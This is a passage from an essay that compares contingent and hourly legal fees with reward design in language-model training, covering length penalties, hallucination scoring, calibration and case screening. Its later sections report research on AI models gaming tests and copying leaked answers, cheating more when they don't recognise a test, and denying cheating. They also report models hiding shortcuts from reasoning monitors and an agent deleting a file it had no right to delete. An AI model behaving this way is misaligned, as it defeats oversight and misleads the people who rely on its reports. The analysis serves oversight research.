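| Charge per unit | Reward after 20 units | Reward after 60 units | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 12,000 | Carrying on |
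| $75, the real cost | 4,500 | 7,500 | Carrying on |
| $225, three times the real cost | 1,500 | −1,500 | Stopping early |

Charging the real cost does no harm, because the extra work is worth more than it costs. Charging three times the real cost creates the same incentive as the one-third fee, because an agent that keeps the full benefit and bears three times the cost will make the same choice as one that keeps a third of the benefit and bears the full cost. In this example, training begins to favour stopping early once the charge passes $150.

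A discount, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives, can have the same effect. If the reward shrinks by 2% with each unit of computing, the $6,000 result is worth about $4,000 after twenty units and the $12,000 result about $3,600 after sixty. Any discount above roughly 1.7% per unit favours stopping early. A strict limit on computing does too. If the developer cuts off every attempt at forty units, the model can't reach the $12,000 result and does best to finish at twenty.

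Charging nothing also has a drawback. If the extra forty units add nothing to the result, both attempts earn 6,000 and training does not favor the short one. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) describes this kind of waste in reasoning models, which use extra tokens on simple questions for little or no improvement. With a charge of $75 per unit, the short attempt would earn 4,500 and the long one 1,500. A well-chosen charge can therefore discourage useless work while preserving useful work, which a one-third fee cannot do for a lawyer.

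The right charge for computing is hard to choose. Developers know what computing costs but seldom know what a correct answer is worth, and the typical reward of 1 for every correct answer does not measure its worth. They are likely to adjust the charge until answers become shorter without much loss of accuracy. However, average accuracy can hide a large loss on hard problems. If a tenth of the test problems are hard, and the charge cuts the success rate on those from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only four percentage points.

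*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) suggests that a developer who tested a model only on easy questions could wrongly conclude that reasoning was hardly needed. The benchmark has a set of simple questions, on which long reasoning is mostly wasted, and a set of harder reasoning problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, got 95.3% of the simple questions right and 9.8% of the hard ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 4, with its reasoning stage turned off, scored 97.4% and 32.1%. These scores do not measure the effect of a length penalty in training, because the questions differed in difficulty and no model had its reward changed.

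A length penalty also has to outweigh any reward the model gets for the extra length. Palandye and colleagues' penalty did not stop their process-only model from repeating itself, but the same penalty might have been severe if the rest of the reward had depended only on the answer.

### Reasoning abandoned too soon

Some reasoning models do give up on an approach too early, even though they go on writing. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, two models from around the start of 2025 whose reasoning anyone could read. On difficult problems, the models often began a promising approach, wrote something like "alternatively", and switched to another. The researchers called this "underthinking".

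On average, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched approach 418% more often. In one problem about ellipses, QwQ's first approach could have led to the answer, but the model dropped it after 411 tokens, tried 24 others, and ended with a guess at token 7,681.

To measure the waste, Wang and colleagues calculated this score for each wrong answer and took the average:

underthinking = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first promising approach ÷ all tokens)

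The ellipse problem scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95%. An answer with no promising approach scores zero, because the model failed to understand the problem and had nothing good to abandon. The results were:

| Test | QwQ: correct answers | QwQ: underthinking | DeepSeek-R1: correct answers | DeepSeek-R1: underthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in a school competition set | 84.3% | 58.2% | 92.5% | 65.4% |
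| Graduate-level science questions | 59.6% | 48.3% | 73.2% | 58.8% |
| 2024 American competition problems (AIME) | 46.7% | 65.0% | 73.3% | 37.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on all three tests, but on two of them a larger share of the text in its wrong answers was wasted, so a more capable model did not always continue with a good approach. Over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one approach that the researchers counted as correct.

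That figure depends on other AI models' judgments of whether each approach could succeed. Those models had the right answer, so they may have rated an approach as promising when its promise was not apparent at the time. In a check on 90 examples, about 82% of their judgments were correct. Hard problems could also cause both the switching and the errors. But Wang and colleagues have some evidence that switching itself does harm. They report that accuracy on difficult tests improved when they made the model less likely to use words that signal a change of approach, without retraining it.

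This is almost the reverse of the lawyer's early settlement. The lawyer stops at twenty hours because the next forty would earn more on other cases. QwQ was not saving effort, since it went on for thousands of tokens after leaving an approach that might have worked. A reward for correct answers also gives no reason to abandon a good approach. One plausible cause is that trying alternatives often helped in training, and the habit spread to problems where persistence would have been better. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's algorithm discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, which may also have contributed to the length of R1's failures.

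A length penalty would reduce the compute spent on these failures but might not make them less frequent. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer to a hard problem immediately and a 10% chance of solving it with sixty units of work. If a correct answer earns one point and the penalty is 0.001 points per unit, guessing earns 0.05 on average and working earns 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, so training favours guessing. If sixty units of work would solve the problem 80% of the time, working earns 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74, and training favours working.

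A developer may want a model to give up on the hardest problems, much as a lawyer and client may both gain from dropping a hopeless case. But a lawyer paid by results will pursue a long shot if enough money is at stake. A model that gets one point for any correct answer has no incentive to try harder on the problems that matter most, unless the developer assigns more points to them.

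## Risk-taking and choice of cases when pay depends on the result

A contingent fee lawyer with a hundred cases can lose some and still earn enough from the others, while most clients have only one case. Critics have therefore long feared that lawyers will gamble with their clients' claims. But a lawyer who earns nothing from a lost case also has a good reason to turn weak cases away.

### One client's gamble and a lawyer's hundred

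Suppose a defendant offers $60,000 to settle. A trial has an even chance of bringing in $180,000 or nothing, and would take $5,000 worth of the lawyer's time. With a one-third fee, the choice looks like this:

| | Settlement | Trial won | Trial lost | Average from trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client keeps | $40,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Lawyer earns, less the cost of a trial | $20,000 | $55,000 | −$5,000 | $25,000 |

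The trial is better for both on average, but a client with medical bills to pay may still want the settlement. Economists model this dislike of risk by assuming that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If money's value to the client is its square root, the settlement is worth √40,000 = 200 and the trial is worth half of √120,000, or about 173. She would then prefer any certain sum above $30,000 to the trial.

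The lawyer can spread the risk. For n independent cases, each with a chance p of success, the typical spread (standard deviation) of the total fees, as a share of their average, is:

√((1 − p) ÷ (p × n))

If each case has an even chance of winning, the spread is 100% of the average for one case and 10% for a hundred. A firm that settled a hundred such cases would earn $2 million. If it took them all to trial, it would earn more than that about 96% of the time, but around fifty of its clients would receive nothing.

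This works only if the cases do not fail together. A hundred claims about the same drug could all fail if a court rejected the scientific evidence behind them. The cost of the trial matters too. If the trial took more than $10,000 of the lawyer's time, the lawyer would rather settle, which is the more familiar conflict with the client.

There is little evidence that lawyers gamble in this way. Danzon's *Contingent Fees* (1983) lists among the traditional objections to the fee that the lawyer is "allegedly more prone to gamble" and so impedes settlement, the opposite of the complaint that lawyers settle too cheaply. None of the legal studies described here measures how often contingent fee lawyers reject offers that a cautious client would accept. Only about 1% of the New York cases that Helland and colleagues studied reached a court decision. That does not look like widespread gambling, although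 the cost of trials and the client's right to accept an offer could also explain the low rate.

Kritzer (2002), in *Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees*, argues that in most cases the main risk is uncertainty about how much the lawyer will recover, how much work it will take and how long the lawyer will have to wait, rather than the chance of recovering nothing. One lawyer he observed had demanded $200,000 and settled for $60,000 just before trial. After paying for a paralegal's time, the lawyer had $12,000 of the fee left for about 300 hours of work, or $40 an hour, compared with a usual rate of $175.

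For this reason, Kritzer measures lawyers' earnings across many cases by dividing total fees by total hours. Suppose a lawyer earns $20,000 from one case in ten hours and loses nine others after working fifty hours on each. The winning case paid $2,000 an hour, a figure like those critics quote, but the ten cases together paid only about $43 an hour. In *Effective Hourly Rates of Contingency-Fee Lawyers*, Brickman (2003) uses competing data to challenge the widely cited finding that contingency-fee lawyers earn about as much as lawyers paid by the hour.

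### Which cases lawyers turn away

A self-interested contingent fee lawyer accepts a case only if the expected fee exceeds the cost of the work. If F is the fee for winning, c the cost of the work and p the chance of winning, the rule is:

p > c ÷ F

Suppose a case needs $20,000 of work and a win would bring in $90,000. A lawyer paid only for a win would receive a fee of $30,000, and so wants a chance of winning above 67%. A lawyer paid by the hour receives $20,000 whether the case is won or lost, and has no financial reason to refuse it as long as the client can pay.

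The contingent fee therefore discourages hopeless cases, but also some good ones. A case with a 40% chance of success would bring in $36,000 on average for $20,000 of work, so client and lawyer together would gain from pursuing it. But the lawyer would turn it down, because a one-third fee would average only $12,000. A larger share makes lawyers less selective. With half the recovery, the lawyer would need only a 44% chance of winning to break even. One Wisconsin lawyer told Kritzer that he would take certain risky cases only if he received 50% of the recovery after a trial. About 60% of the cases in Kritzer's survey had the standard one-third fee, but another 31% had a percentage that varied, usually with how far the case went.

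Kritzer compares contingent fee lawyers to portfolio managers who invest their time in risky cases. In 1995, he asked Wisconsin lawyers how many people had contacted them about a possible case in the previous year, and how many they had taken on as clients. The busiest practices were by far the most selective:

| Enquiries in a year | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50% |
| 11–25 | 53% |
| 26–75 | 52% |
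| 76–200 | 35% |
| 201–1,000 | 38% |
| Over 1,000 | 8% |

The average lawyer accepted 49% of enquiries, but the lawyers as a group accepted only 34%, because those who received the most enquiries tended to accept a smaller share. In a separate survey of Texas lawyers that Kritzer cites, firms took on about a quarter of the people who called. Lawyers with the most routine cases took on 35%, while those with the largest and most complex cases took on 17%.

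Doubts about whether the other side was legally responsible explained 47% of the Wisconsin refusals, low damages 17%, and a combination of the two 13%. Some of the people lawyers turned away because of low damages must have had strong claims that were too small to pay for the work. The survey relied on lawyers' own estimates and included no comparison with hourly lawyers, who may refuse many people for other reasons. It shows that contingent fee lawyers are selective, but not how much of this is due to the fee.

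### When states limit contingent fees

Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, looked for the effect of the fee by studying legal limits on it. If a limit makes contingent fees less profitable, they reasoned, more lawyers will charge by the hour and fewer will screen their cases. They used two sets of data:

- a comparison of US states in 1992, some of which limited contingent fees
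- malpractice claims in Florida before and after the state limited contingent fees in 1985

They tested the state data with difference-in-differences. Data from a single year can't show what changed after fee limits took effect, so this method needs another comparison, such as the gap between malpractice and other injury cases. If that gap differs between states with and without limits on malpractice fees, the limits may be responsible.

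Helland and Tabarrok concluded that hourly fees encourage lawyers to file weaker cases and take longer to settle them. *Give the Lawyer his Cut* (2005), a post on Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution, gives some of the figures. In states that limited contingent fees, plaintiffs dropped 18% of cases before trial without receiving a settlement, compared with 5% in states where lawyers could take their usual third. Malpractice cases took 22% longer to settle in the states with limits. In Florida, time to settlement rose 13% in the 300 days after the limit took effect.

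Critics doubted that the limits had made lawyers switch to hourly billing. Giacalone (2005), in *trivializing economics (Tabarrok and Helland)*, objected to the study's premises and named Brickman among its other critics. In *More on Contingent Fees* (2005), Tabarrok compared the limits to a ban on tipping, which would raise waiters' wages. He added that the study's main results did not depend on this theory, because dropped cases and delays had increased whatever the reason.

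The reason lawyers drop cases matters when judging the quality of those cases. Suppose a case should bring in $60,000 on average and needs another $15,000 of work. A lawyer with a one-third share expects a $20,000 fee and carries on, while one limited to 20% expects $12,000 and drops the case. The limit leads to more dropped cases even though the cases are no weaker. *Settlement Out of Court* (Danzon and Lillard, 1983) gives some support to this explanation. It estimated that cutting both sides' costs of going to verdict by 30% would reduce the percentage of malpractice claims dropped without payment, which suggests that plaintiffs abandon some claims because of the cost.

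The delays are better evidence of a switch to hourly billing. Watanabe's model predicts that a fee limit alone would shorten disputes, because a lawyer with a smaller share has less reason to keep paying the costs. But such a lawyer might also leave the file untouched for longer. Florida's experience is harder to interpret because another rule changed at around the same time. From 1980 to 1985, the loser of a malpractice case in the state had to pay the winner's legal fees.

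There is reasonable evidence that contingent fees speed up settlement. The evidence that they improve the quality of cases is weaker, because it depends on treating a dropped case as a bad one.

### Guessing when a wrong answer costs nothing

A language model faces a similar choice when it can either answer a question or decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They argue that common scoring methods encourage models to answer too often. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

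Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with a chance p of being right scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it declines, so guessing raises its average score whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the developer wants the model to have before it answers. Answering then pays when:

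p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) The average scores for answering are then:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
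| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The rule is the same as the lawyer's rule for accepting a case, although none of these sources draws the parallel. In the $90,000 case, the lawyer gains $10,000 after costs by winning and loses $20,000 worth of work by losing. The penalty is twice the reward, so the threshold for accepting the case is a two-thirds chance of winning. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model is like a lawyer who can take on cases without doing any work and would therefore accept every client.

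Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine marked answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They want the main tests to state the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one could each be best under a different penalty, with nothing in the instructions to show which penalty applied.

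They argue from the incentives these tests create, and did not train identical models with different penalties to see which hallucinated more. They also trace some hallucinations to an earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after that stage. Scoring does not cause those errors, but it can discourage the model from learning to decline. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline when it is unsure.

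### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another remedy is to have the model answer every question but state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with this reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 100% confidence, it gets 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.2. If it reports 60%, it gets 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36.

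The model earns the highest average reward, p − p(1 − p) = p², by reporting the true chance p that its answer is right. Since p² rises with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It still gains by guessing on a hard question, but only if it reports that the answer is probably wrong.

Statisticians often score forecasts with a logarithmic penalty, which also rewards accurate confidence but has no upper limit. In the same example, an honest report of 60% would bring an average penalty of 0.67 and so an average reward of −0.07. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and report zero confidence, which would earn 0. Damani and colleagues warn of this incentive, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise stresses that the squared penalty avoids it because that penalty can never exceed 1.

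Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs for two thirds of the questions. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.30.

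| | Correct answers | Calibration error | Correct answers on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

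The comparison may overstate the method's benefit a little, because the model rewarded only for correct answers was never trained to state its confidence. But asking that model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On other datasets, the average error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* nevertheless presents the method as a drop-in replacement for the all-or-nothing reward.

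### Tasks that teach the model nothing

A model in training cannot turn down tasks, so the developer screens them. This screening matters under group-relative training, DeepSeek's method of comparing each attempt with the average of its group, because the model learns nothing from some tasks.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one of sixteen attempts succeeds, the average is 1/16, so the successful attempt scores 15/16 above it and each of the others scores 1/16 below. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every attempt scores the average, and the rewards give no basis for making any attempt more or less likely.

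For a task on which each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that a group of sixteen contains both successes and failures is:

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is almost 100% when p is 50% and 81% when p is 10%, but only 15% when p is 1% or 99%. A developer can therefore save compute by choosing moderately difficult tasks, but must keep replacing them as the model improves. A contingent fee lawyer instead prefers cases that are likely to win. The lawyer in the $90,000 case would refuse an even chance of winning but would gladly take a 99% chance.

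However, leaving out impossible tasks can remove the model's best chances to learn to say "I don't know." Suppose a model attempts an unanswerable question sixteen times, guessing in twelve attempts and saying "I don't know" in four. Under all-or-nothing scoring, every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing. If wrong answers earn −3 and "I don't know" still earns 0, the average is −2.25, so training makes "I don't know" more likely and guessing less likely. Damani and colleagues' reward similarly favors lower confidence on such questions, because a wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81 and one given with 20% confidence earns −0.04. These conclusions follow from the formulas, not from an experiment. They also hold only if the attempts vary, since a model that guesses all sixteen times with the same confidence still learns nothing.

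Declining to answer is the closest a model comes to turning away a case, and a model declines only if its training has made declining worthwhile. The evidence on how lawyers screen cases applies more directly to companies that sell AI services. For example, a company that charges only for the customer complaints its AI system resolves has a reason to avoid clients whose complaints are difficult, just as an injury lawyer has a reason to refuse a doubtful claim.

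## Whether results or records of work are easier to falsify

Supporters of process-based supervision worry that an AI system trained on results will fake them, while supporters of outcome-based supervision worry that a system trained on its work will fake the account of that work. How easy it is to fake a result or a record depends largely on who produces it. Lawyers write their own timesheets, but a settlement is hard to fake because the money comes from an opponent who would rather keep it. In AI, results can be easier to fake than records, because a system may be able to tamper with the test that measures its success, while the computer it works on automatically logs every action it takes.

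### What contingent fee lawyers ask for

Money from an opponent is real, but it may not be what the client most wanted. Kritzer gives an example from the legal scholar Carrie Menkel-Meadow. Ms Brown buys a used car that keeps breaking down, loses her job because she is often late, and sues the dealer. She needs reliable transport, and the dealer wants to keep his profit and his reputation. He could give her another car with a long warranty, then repair the first one and sell it again.

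A lawyer on a one-third fee can't collect that share when the settlement is a car. Suppose the dealer would give Ms Brown either a replacement worth $9,000 to her or $6,000 in cash. The car is better for her, because she would keep only $4,000 of the cash, but her lawyer would earn $2,000 from the cash and nothing from the car.

Kritzer looked for this effect in telephone interviews with lawyers about cases that had closed in 1978. He classified each lawyer's demands or offers as money only, other things only, or a mixture. He then repeated the comparison using only cases in which the lawyer could put a monetary value on what was at stake.

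| | Hourly lawyers | Contingent fee lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: money only | 51% | 77% |
| All cases: other things only | 19% | 3% |
| Stakes stated in money: money only | 63% | 78% |
| Stakes stated in money: other things only | 5% | 1% |

Kritzer wondered how the lawyers in the 3% expected to get paid.

Contingent fee lawyers normally refuse cases that cannot produce money, so part of the difference arises before any negotiation begins. In the second comparison, which covers only cases with stakes stated in money, the gap in purely monetary demands shrinks from 26 percentage points to 15, and the gap in purely nonmonetary demands shrinks from 16 points to 4. On these figures, the choice of cases accounts for about two fifths of the first gap and three quarters of the second.

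The fee may not explain all of the remaining gap either. Most of the hourly lawyers in the same survey represented defendants, who may have had things other than money to offer. Kritzer thought that contingent fee lawyers who regularly preferred nonmonetary settlements would go out of business. His suggested remedies included making the defendant pay the lawyer for time spent, or paying for such settlements from a fund financed by a levy on contingent fees.

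By inference, rewarding an AI system for passing tests could narrow its work in a similar way. A model trained only on whether its program passes gets no reward for pointing out that the customer needs a different program.

### Contingent fees in criminal defence

The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to charge contingent fees for criminal defense, as do most US jurisdictions. One traditional reason is that an acquittal brings in no money to pay the lawyer. This reason is weak, because the client could set the money aside before the trial.

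The conflict over guilty pleas is more serious. Suppose a lawyer gets $20,000 for an acquittal and nothing otherwise. The prosecutor offers one year in prison for a guilty plea. A trial has a 30% chance of acquittal, but a conviction would bring ten years. The client faces an average of seven years at trial, so would probably prefer the plea. The lawyer earns nothing from the plea and an average of $6,000 from the trial, so a self-interested lawyer would recommend the trial if it took less than $6,000 worth of time.

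A more finely graded fee could remove this conflict. If the lawyer earned $2,000 for every year below ten, the plea would bring $18,000 and the trial would still bring $6,000 on average. But it would not remove the temptation to win dishonestly, another common reason for the ban. A false alibi that raised the chance of acquittal from 30% to 60% would add $6,000 to the lawyer's average fee under either arrangement. A lawyer on a flat fee would earn nothing extra from the alibi, though an acquittal might help the lawyer's reputation.

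Lawyers in civil cases face the same temptation. In a $90,000 injury case with a one-third fee, false testimony that raised the chance of winning by 30 percentage points would raise the lawyer's expected fee by $9,000, and the rules allow this kind of fee. The ban therefore reflects a judgment about how much temptation is acceptable when someone's liberty is at stake. It is not evidence that contingent fees make criminal lawyers cheat, because so few criminal lawyers can work under them.

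Winning an acquittal with a false alibi is more like reward hacking than forging a receipt is. The jury really does acquit, just as a program may really pass its tests, but the false alibi defeats the purpose of the trial.

### Cheating on tests

A lawyer cannot write the jury's verdict, but a coding agent often works on the same computer as the tests used to evaluate its work. The agent may be able to weaken the tests, find an existing answer, or write a program that works only on the examples tested.

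In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models unfamiliar problems in an environment built so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for an answer to copy, mostly on the hardest problems, and some searched much more persistently than others. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answers had leaked.

Gui tested finished models, so the experiment cannot confirm why they cheat. Training on results is a plausible cause, because models exploit flawed tasks substantially more often after reinforcement learning on reasoning. Training on successful attempts could also explain why models cheat most on the hardest problems. If a shortcut passes 90% of the time, each round of this training multiplies the odds that the model uses it by about 1.1 on an easy problem, where honest work succeeds 80% of the time, but by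 nine on a hard problem, where honest work succeeds 10% of the time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. In those cases, both the result and the model's own account of it were false.

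Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

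Gray Swan also counts cases where an agent achieves a real result by crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage did so by deleting a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The low rates for the best models are compatible with Gui's finding, because a model that hunts for an answer on a few very hard problems may seldom cheat on ordinary tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning can differ widely in how often they cheat, so training on results does not make frequent cheating inevitable.

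Low rates may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this line because it seemed the most likely to have an effect. Still, a developer who relies on announced tests could underestimate cheating, much as a client could learn little from an audit that the law firm expected.

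### Whether cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on a programming task could also affect a system's behaviour elsewhere. In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on invented documents to make it better at reward hacking, then gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of its attempts, its behaviour worsened on all six tests for wider misconduct. In a comparison run on the same tasks, a penalty discouraged cheating and the wider misconduct did not increase.

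*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce the result with openly available models and tasks. The models consistently learned to cheat. They also behaved very badly on some of the wider tests, but not consistently on all of them.

The evidence is clearer that cheating on small matters leads to cheating on larger ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm, successful cheating that required serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. After training only on tasks where nobody was supervising, successful cheating that required evading supervision rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the models did not have to generalise very far.

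None of the legal studies described here tests for a similar spread, in which lawyers who pad their hours under one fee arrangement also become more likely to mislead clients about other matters.

### Time entries and what reviewers can see

A time entry usually gives the date, the lawyer's name, a description of the task and the time spent, often in tenths of an hour. Corporate clients issue billing guidelines that restrict what they will pay for. The guidelines may require a paralegal to do routine work instead of a partner, for example. Staff, software or outside auditors then check the entries. An auditor may also compare the entries with the work the lawyers produced, their expenses and the rates other firms charge, during the case or after it ends.

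Guidelines often forbid block billing, in which a lawyer lists several tasks in one entry with a single total. Suppose an entry reads "call with client, research, draft motion: 6.0 hours". A reviewer cannot tell whether the research took one hour or four. If the lawyer must record 0.3 hours for the call, 2.2 for the research and 3.5 for the motion, the client can compare the first figure with its own phone records and the other two with the time spent on similar tasks. The State Bar of California has estimated that block billing typically inflates a bill by 10% to 30%.

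Separate entries make false ones easier to catch but do not prevent them. If a lawyer spends six hours on a brief and records 7.5, the bill for that task is 25% too high. Comparing it with other briefs will not reveal this if they normally take five to ten hours.

Some false records can't be detected from a single client's bill. A lawyer who spends five hours on research that is useful in three similar cases might bill each client for all five. Each client would see a reasonable entry, and only someone with access to all three accounts could see that the lawyer had billed fifteen hours for five hours of work. Many lawyers in Ross's surveys admitted to double billing.

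Outside auditors can find large sums to dispute. The auditing firm Stuart Maue said that in 2006 it had examined more than $400 million of fees and expenses from litigation over the painkiller OxyContin, and that the negotiated settlement cut the total by $200 million. The cut does not show that half the recorded work was false, because a client may dispute an honest hour if the rate was too high or the task unnecessary, and a negotiated cut also depends on each side's bargaining power. An auditing firm also has a commercial interest in publicising large reductions.

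Experienced reviewers in *Better Bill GPT* scored poorly even at checking entries against written rules. Choi's theory that monitoring restrains hourly lawyers therefore depends on clients having evidence beyond the bill. Clients can verify court appearances more easily, and they can read a finished brief.

Payment also affects how accurate the record is. Lawyers in North Carolina may have stopped rounding up their hours once they were paid flat fees, because rounding up no longer earned them more. But when pay doesn't depend on the record, a lawyer who expects nobody to read a timesheet may fill it in carelessly.

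### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Developers can read it for signs of cheating, much as clients read time entries, though this comparison is an inference. Unlike a lawyer, who can win a case without a timesheet, a model may need its written reasoning to solve a hard problem, which makes the reasoning harder to replace with a false account. But a simple shortcut takes little reasoning, so a model can easily use one without mentioning it.

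A mistake in training at Google produced unusually direct evidence of this. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. As it progressed:

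- words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning
- features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions
- the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

A developer who monitored only what the model wrote would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. To illustrate what probably happened, suppose the model initially took 100 shortcuts in every 1,000 attempts, and that shortcuts became 26% more common, as the features did. The shortcuts it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

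In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the model kept mentioning reward hacking about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty, not training in general, made the model stop mentioning it in the other run.

The arithmetic of rewards shows why. Suppose an honest attempt at a difficult task succeeds 30% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and success earns one point. The developer could deduct a point when the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. Alternatively, the developer could inspect the finished work, catch 80% of shortcuts and deduct a point for each one caught. The average rewards would be:

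| | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning a shortcut | Penalty after inspecting the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut that the model mentions | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut that the model does not mention | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

With no penalty, hiding a shortcut earns the model no extra reward. A penalty for mentioning a shortcut makes honest work more rewarding than open cheating, but taking the shortcut without mentioning it is still the most rewarding. Inspecting the work makes honest work the most rewarding choice whatever the model writes, as long as the developer catches more than 70% of shortcuts. Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

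Reasoning can be inaccurate even when it is left out of the reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. These models were trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The penalty, which was not aimed at admissions of cheating, may have kept the reasoning close to the original model's honest-sounding style while the rewards changed what the model did.

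An agent's description of its finished work can mislead a careful reader too. While testing Fable 5.2, peralice saw that an automatic grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that peralice first suspected the grader was wrong. Only the code showed that the grader was right, because the explanations gave slightly different numbers and the differences changed what the code did.

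More capable models may also have more control over what they reveal. The publication Transformer reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. This ability does not show how often the model hides information, but OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

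### Detectors that learn from attempts

Developers can also train a separate program to detect cheating from examples, but someone must decide which examples count as cheating. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two definitions. The first counted any attempted shortcut. The second counted a shortcut only if it succeeded, meaning that the agent's code passed the tests the agent could see but failed a hidden set.

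The dataset contains 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. An AI judge labelled most of the attempts using the problem, the finished files and the test results, and a fixed rule labelled the rest. The model was instructed to pass by any means necessary, so the data don't measure how often it would cheat in ordinary use.

The researchers scored each detector by showing it pairs of attempts at the same problem, one honest and one using a shortcut. The score was the proportion of pairs in which the detector found the shortcut more suspicious, so guessing would score 0.5. Where the agent could edit the visible tests, detectors that read the model's internal states did as follows:

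| Examples used for training | Score at spotting attempts |
|---|---|
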